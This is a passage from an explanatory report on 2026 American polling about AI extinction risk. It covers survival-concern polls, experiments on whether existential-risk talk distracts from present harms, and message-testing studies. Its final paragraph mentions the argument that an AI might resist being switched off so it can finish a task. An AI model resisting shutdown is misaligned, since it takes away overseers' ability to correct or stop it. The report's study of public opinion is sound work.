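Three polls asked specifically about human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people about their concern. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked people to rate the risk. Public First conducted the third poll online for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported it.

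| Poll, 2026 | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very concerned 38%; somewhat concerned 35% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? (paraphrase) | High risk 33% | The Pulse of NH |
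| Public First, 13–15 September | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | Almost certain 17%; significant risk 20%; moderate risk 26% | The Blaze |

Headlines about the Quinnipiac poll gave the total of 73%, more than twice the 33% in the ABC poll. Most of the difference comes from people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The strongest answers are much closer, at 38% in the Quinnipiac poll, 33% in the ABC poll and 37% in the Public First poll (if its top two answers are combined). These figures don't measure how likely people think a disaster is, since a person can reasonably be very concerned about one they consider unlikely.

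Most people also fear other harms from AI more than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

Public opinion on what to do about AI depends partly on the choices a poll offers. When Public First asked whether to pause or continue AI development, 48% favoured a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

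### Opinion before and after September 2026

Coxon's warning put human extinction in the headlines, but general opinion of AI seems to have changed little afterwards. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had already risen 11 points since April 2025, before the warning, and was 53% at the end of September, three weeks after it.

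In Pew's longer series, concern rose mainly even earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, when Pew last asked.

People also thought AI was moving too fast well before September. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow it down in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who said so at 63% in February 2026. AP-NORC's September figure was almost the same, at 64%, but the two polls are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said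 they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of three answers about the pace. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in February and about 65% did in September. Differences in wording and method could easily explain that apparent fall.

These questions could have missed a change in fear of extinction. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good would give the same answer after reading Coxon's thread, even if the thread had made them much more frightened.

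### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics who focus on AI ethics make the same complaint, which rests on the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms such as bias and misinformation. Researchers call this claim the *distraction hypothesis*.

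Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the uniform style of the New York Times. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read about existential risk than in the control group.

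| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these differences remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: both figures for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm. So the headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

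The only result that supports the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Still, the title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than the results, which show no consistent distraction. The experiments also reminded people of each kind of harm by asking about it directly. In daily life, a person who has just read about extinction might not think about biased hiring software at all.

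Critics often worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government office has a fixed budget, so money for one danger can mean less for another even if voters worry about both.

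*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment and made technology executives more prominent. For each effect, they need to show that it happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it took attention away from present harms. The causal step is often weak. ChatGPT's success may have attracted the investment, and the resulting rush to build AI may have made more people worry about extinction. The argument is stronger where executives use distant dangers to argue for self-regulation. The British AI Security Institute's decision not to focus on bias shows that an official body can narrow its remit, but evidence from the people who made the decision would be needed to establish that talk of extinction caused it.

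### Which messages and speakers persuade people

Campaigners want to know which risks will move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

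The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well, but it doesn't measure whether any message changed an opinion or led anyone to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health category. Trippenbach and two co-authors work for organisations that want stronger action on AI, though that gives them no obvious reason to favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction.

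The paper attributes the weak result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, and argues that it is hard to hold people's attention on existential risk. Coxon's thread on that subject later drew about 170 million views. The two findings are compatible, because a message can attract huge attention without making people act. The thread also came from an insider, whereas the test messages were short slogans.

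A longer explanation may have more effect. At a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

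People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. But there was no control group, Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to come, and its average estimate before the talk was three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Field's small randomised experiment with short texts had found almost no change among experts.

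People's reactions to a warning also depend on who gives it. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who give some of the most widely reported warnings. It is less clear how people react when they learn that a speaker has ties to effective altruism. Among people in the Pulse survey who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may have damaged the movement's reputation, or people who follow it closely enough to know about FTX may have had other reasons to dislike it. Only about 1% of the 5,600 respondents, or 56 people, passed the test, so the comparison rests on very few answers. It also concerns the movement's reputation rather than trust in a warning about AI.

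An experiment could test the effect of the label directly. Researchers would show everyone the same warning but randomly describe the speaker as an AI researcher, an AI researcher funded by effective altruists, or the same funded researcher with a note that critics call the movement a cult. They should ask separately whether people trust the speaker and whether they believe the warning. Most people would first need an explanation of effective altruism, and its wording could affect the result. When Pulse described the movement mainly as an effort to find the most effective charities, 57% of people who hadn't heard of it responded positively and only 7% negatively.

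### How ideas travel without their source

At most 2% of adults could explain effective altruism in 2025, and 73% were concerned about human survival in September 2026. Even if awareness had not changed and everyone who could explain it was concerned, they would make up less than 3% of concerned adults. So very few people can have become concerned by knowingly adopting the movement's ideas.

The communities' ideas can still influence people who don't know where those ideas came from. Kestin and Soares note, for example, that 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Voters could agree with it without knowing who had written it or what else the writers believed. The communities also influenced the public indirectly through the AI companies they helped to start or staff, whose products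 and announcements reach far more people than LessWrong does.

But some of the concern would exist without them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about machines killing people, he mentioned *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, sixteen years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so worry about work may make people more likely to believe in other dangers.

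Pollsters could learn more about where the fear comes from by asking people why an AI might harm humanity. People who say it would hate us, or wake up and rebel, probably got the idea from films. People who say it might resist being switched off because it has a task to finish are repeating an argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much to spread, even if they have never heard of either man.
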